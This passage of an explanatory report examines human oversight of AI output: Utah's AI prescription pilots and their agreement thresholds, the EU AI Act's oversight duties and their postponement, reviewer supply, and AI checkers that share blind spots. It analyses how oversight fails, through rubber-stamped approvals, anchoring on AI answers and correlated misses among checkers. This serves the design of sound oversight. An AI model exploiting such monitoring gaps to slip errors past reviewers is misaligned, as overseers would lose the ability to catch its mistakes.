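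Doctronic's pilot has been too small to settle the matter. It received 2,317 requests between January and September 2026, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them, according to state data that the radio station KUER published and Nonalgorithmic summarises. If the medicines formed ten groups, the first stage alone would cover 2,500 requests. The company says its AI agreed with doctors 97% of the time and no patient was harmed. Ten volunteer clinicians are now checking the results for the state. In 13 of the renewals reviewed, two physicians both disagreed with the AI about safety.

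In April 2026, early in the pilot, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board called for the state to suspend it. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) because a physician was still approving every renewal. The board's chair, Alan Smith, said in KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) that he feared nothing would happen until patients had died. The state's answer was reasonable for the first stage, but the board was mainly worried about later stages. About three months into the pilot, an update from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, but also no robust evidence of benefits.

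A third Utah pilot, run by the company Legion, has explicit pass marks. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with the AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, after which they check random samples every month. An AI that physicians should disagree with 3% of the time would still have about a one-in-eight chance of passing the first stage by luck. It would almost certainly fail the second stage, but by then about 30 patients would have had a questionable prescription.

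Agreement is also an imperfect measure of safety. Physicians who see the AI's answer first may accept it too easily, which would raise the agreement rate and loosen oversight sooner. A better test would have some physicians decide without seeing the AI's answer.

### Does the law require a person to check each output?

The best-known legal duty of human oversight, Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, does not generally require a person to check each output. It requires developers to design systems that the law classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. How much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, autonomy and setting.

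Individual results must be checked for only one use, the remote identification of people from biometric data such as their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. European or national lawmakers who consider this rule disproportionate can exempt police, border control and asylum authorities from the second confirmation.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, that law took effect on 27 July 2026. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for those uses, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that the EU already regulates for safety.

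One reason for the delay is that the technical standards meant to tell companies how to comply are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had come out by then. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and argues that the EU has only given itself more time. Hospitals and banks still have little guidance on how many people they will need for oversight.

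American law on human review varies by trade and by state. Federal payment rules require a physician to be involved in every Medicare scan, while Utah can waive some of its own rules for a pilot. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that such a waiver can't override federal law. She asked whether Nolla's AI is a medical device that needs federal approval, and whether federal law allows software to prescribe at all.

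### Lasting jobs or signatures?

Some people expect legal duties to keep reviewers employed however good AI becomes. American radiology supports this view, because a physician must read each scan, so growth in scanning has increased demand for radiologists. Article 26(2) of the AI Act also requires organisations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, which they can't do with software alone.

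Others expect the duties to produce little more than signatures. If the law required the 104 reviewers in the first table to sign everything, they would keep their jobs but have only nine seconds per output by year five, too little for much real review. Something similar has already happened at the software company that doubled its output, where most of the extra approvals came without comment, although no law required them.

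Legal duties seem most likely to create real review work when the rule covers each item, someone pays for the time and the person who signs faces consequences if the work is wrong. Radiology meets all three conditions. Medicare pays for the reading, and a patient can sue the radiologist. Article 14 of the EU AI Act mostly doesn't require a person to review each item. Under it, ten people could oversee a system that makes a million decisions a day if they could understand it, notice when it went wrong and stop it. The Act will probably create some skilled monitoring jobs, but their number won't grow with the volume of output.

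Employers are already creating jobs that involve overseeing AI. Armstrong and Shah describe customer service staff who used to talk to customers and now oversee conversations between customers and a bot. If one person can watch five conversations at once, the company needs far fewer staff for the same number of customers, even though a person oversees every conversation.

A regulator could test reviewers with planted errors, which would make it harder for them to approve AI output without properly checking it. An employer whose reviewers caught too few errors would then have to give them more time or fewer items. Employers would be responsible for catching mistakes rather than just for employing overseers, but this would cost more, and the AI Act doesn't explicitly require it.

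### Where will the next reviewers come from?

Reviewers usually learn to judge work by doing it, and AI is taking over much of the simpler work on which beginners practise. This affects the supply of experts only after a long delay. Suppose a profession has 100 expert reviewers, and each year four leave and are replaced by four people who have finished eight years of junior work. If employers halve their junior hiring today, the number of experts stays at 100 for eight years. After that, only two new experts arrive each year. If 4% of the experts still leave annually, 83 remain after ten years of reduced arrivals, and the number eventually settles at 50. Employers who restore junior hiring when they notice the shortage must wait another eight years for the additional experts.

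Some trades show early signs of this. In Quebec, for example, many experienced translators have become less willing to supervise students. Houck points out that code review also teaches junior programmers how experienced colleagues think. RADAR's developers acknowledge that people may pass on less knowledge as automated review expands, and advise companies to watch for this.

Other evidence is more reassuring. American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training posts in 2026, although that may be because the law keeps radiologists busy. Armstrong and Shah found that AI had no consistent effect on the skills jobs require. At the companies they studied, some AI tools let novices do work that used to require experience, while others required at least as much expertise as before from the people in charge.

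The shortage of future experts is therefore a plausible risk that nobody has measured well. Employers can reduce it by paying beginners to do some work that AI could do. For example, a firm could have trainees do a random 300 items from scratch each month, then compare their answers with the AI's and have an expert settle the differences. The trainees would get practice, and the firm would get an estimate of the AI's error rate from people who hadn't seen its answers. But a firm that trains people bears the whole cost, and its competitors can hire them afterwards, so many firms will probably train too few.

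### Can AI check AI?

AI checkers don't have to spend years in training, and a firm can run as many as it can afford, so in principle they could keep up with any growth in output. Their limit is how often they miss the same errors as one another and as the AI that did the work.

Suppose a firm produces 10,000 AI outputs a day, 2% of them wrong, and runs five AI checkers that each miss 20% of the 200 errors. If the checkers miss errors independently, all five miss a given error about three times in 10,000, so one error gets through roughly every 16 days. But suppose 5% of the errors are of a kind that none of the checkers can recognise, perhaps because they all learned the same false fact. Each checker still misses 20% overall, but ten errors now get through every day, and adding any number of such checkers would make almost no difference.

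More checkers also create more work for people. If each one independently flags 2% of good outputs by mistake, five together flag nearly 10%. People would then spend about 78 hours a day on false alarms.

Evidence from software suggests that AI checkers are useful but miss some of the same problems as other reviewers. In the test of AI code reviewers by Yang, He and colleagues, the best one was about 1.8 times as likely to miss a bug that had got past human reviewers as one they had caught. If people and AI missed bugs independently, it should have missed both kinds about equally often, but some bugs are hard for everyone. The overlap could well be larger when one language model checks another's work, or its own, because writer and checker may have been trained on much of the same material.

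Using different kinds of checks reduces the overlap. RADAR combines a language model, automated tests, and tools that search code for known faults. When a test runs a program and compares the result with the right answer, the outcome doesn't depend on how convincing the code looks. Such tests are easy to write for a sorting function but much harder for a legal argument or a translated poem, so AI checking will probably replace more human review in software than in law or literature.

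People are still needed to estimate how many errors all the checkers miss, since the checkers can't detect those errors themselves. In the example with ten undetected errors a day, about one in 1,000 of the outputs that pass every checker is wrong. To show that the rate was lower than that, reviewers would need to check about 3,000 of these outputs and find no errors, which would take 250 hours. That is less than a third of the time needed to review one day's full output at the start, and it doesn't increase when output doubles. The firm would have to repeat this check whenever it changed the AI that does the work or the ones that check it.
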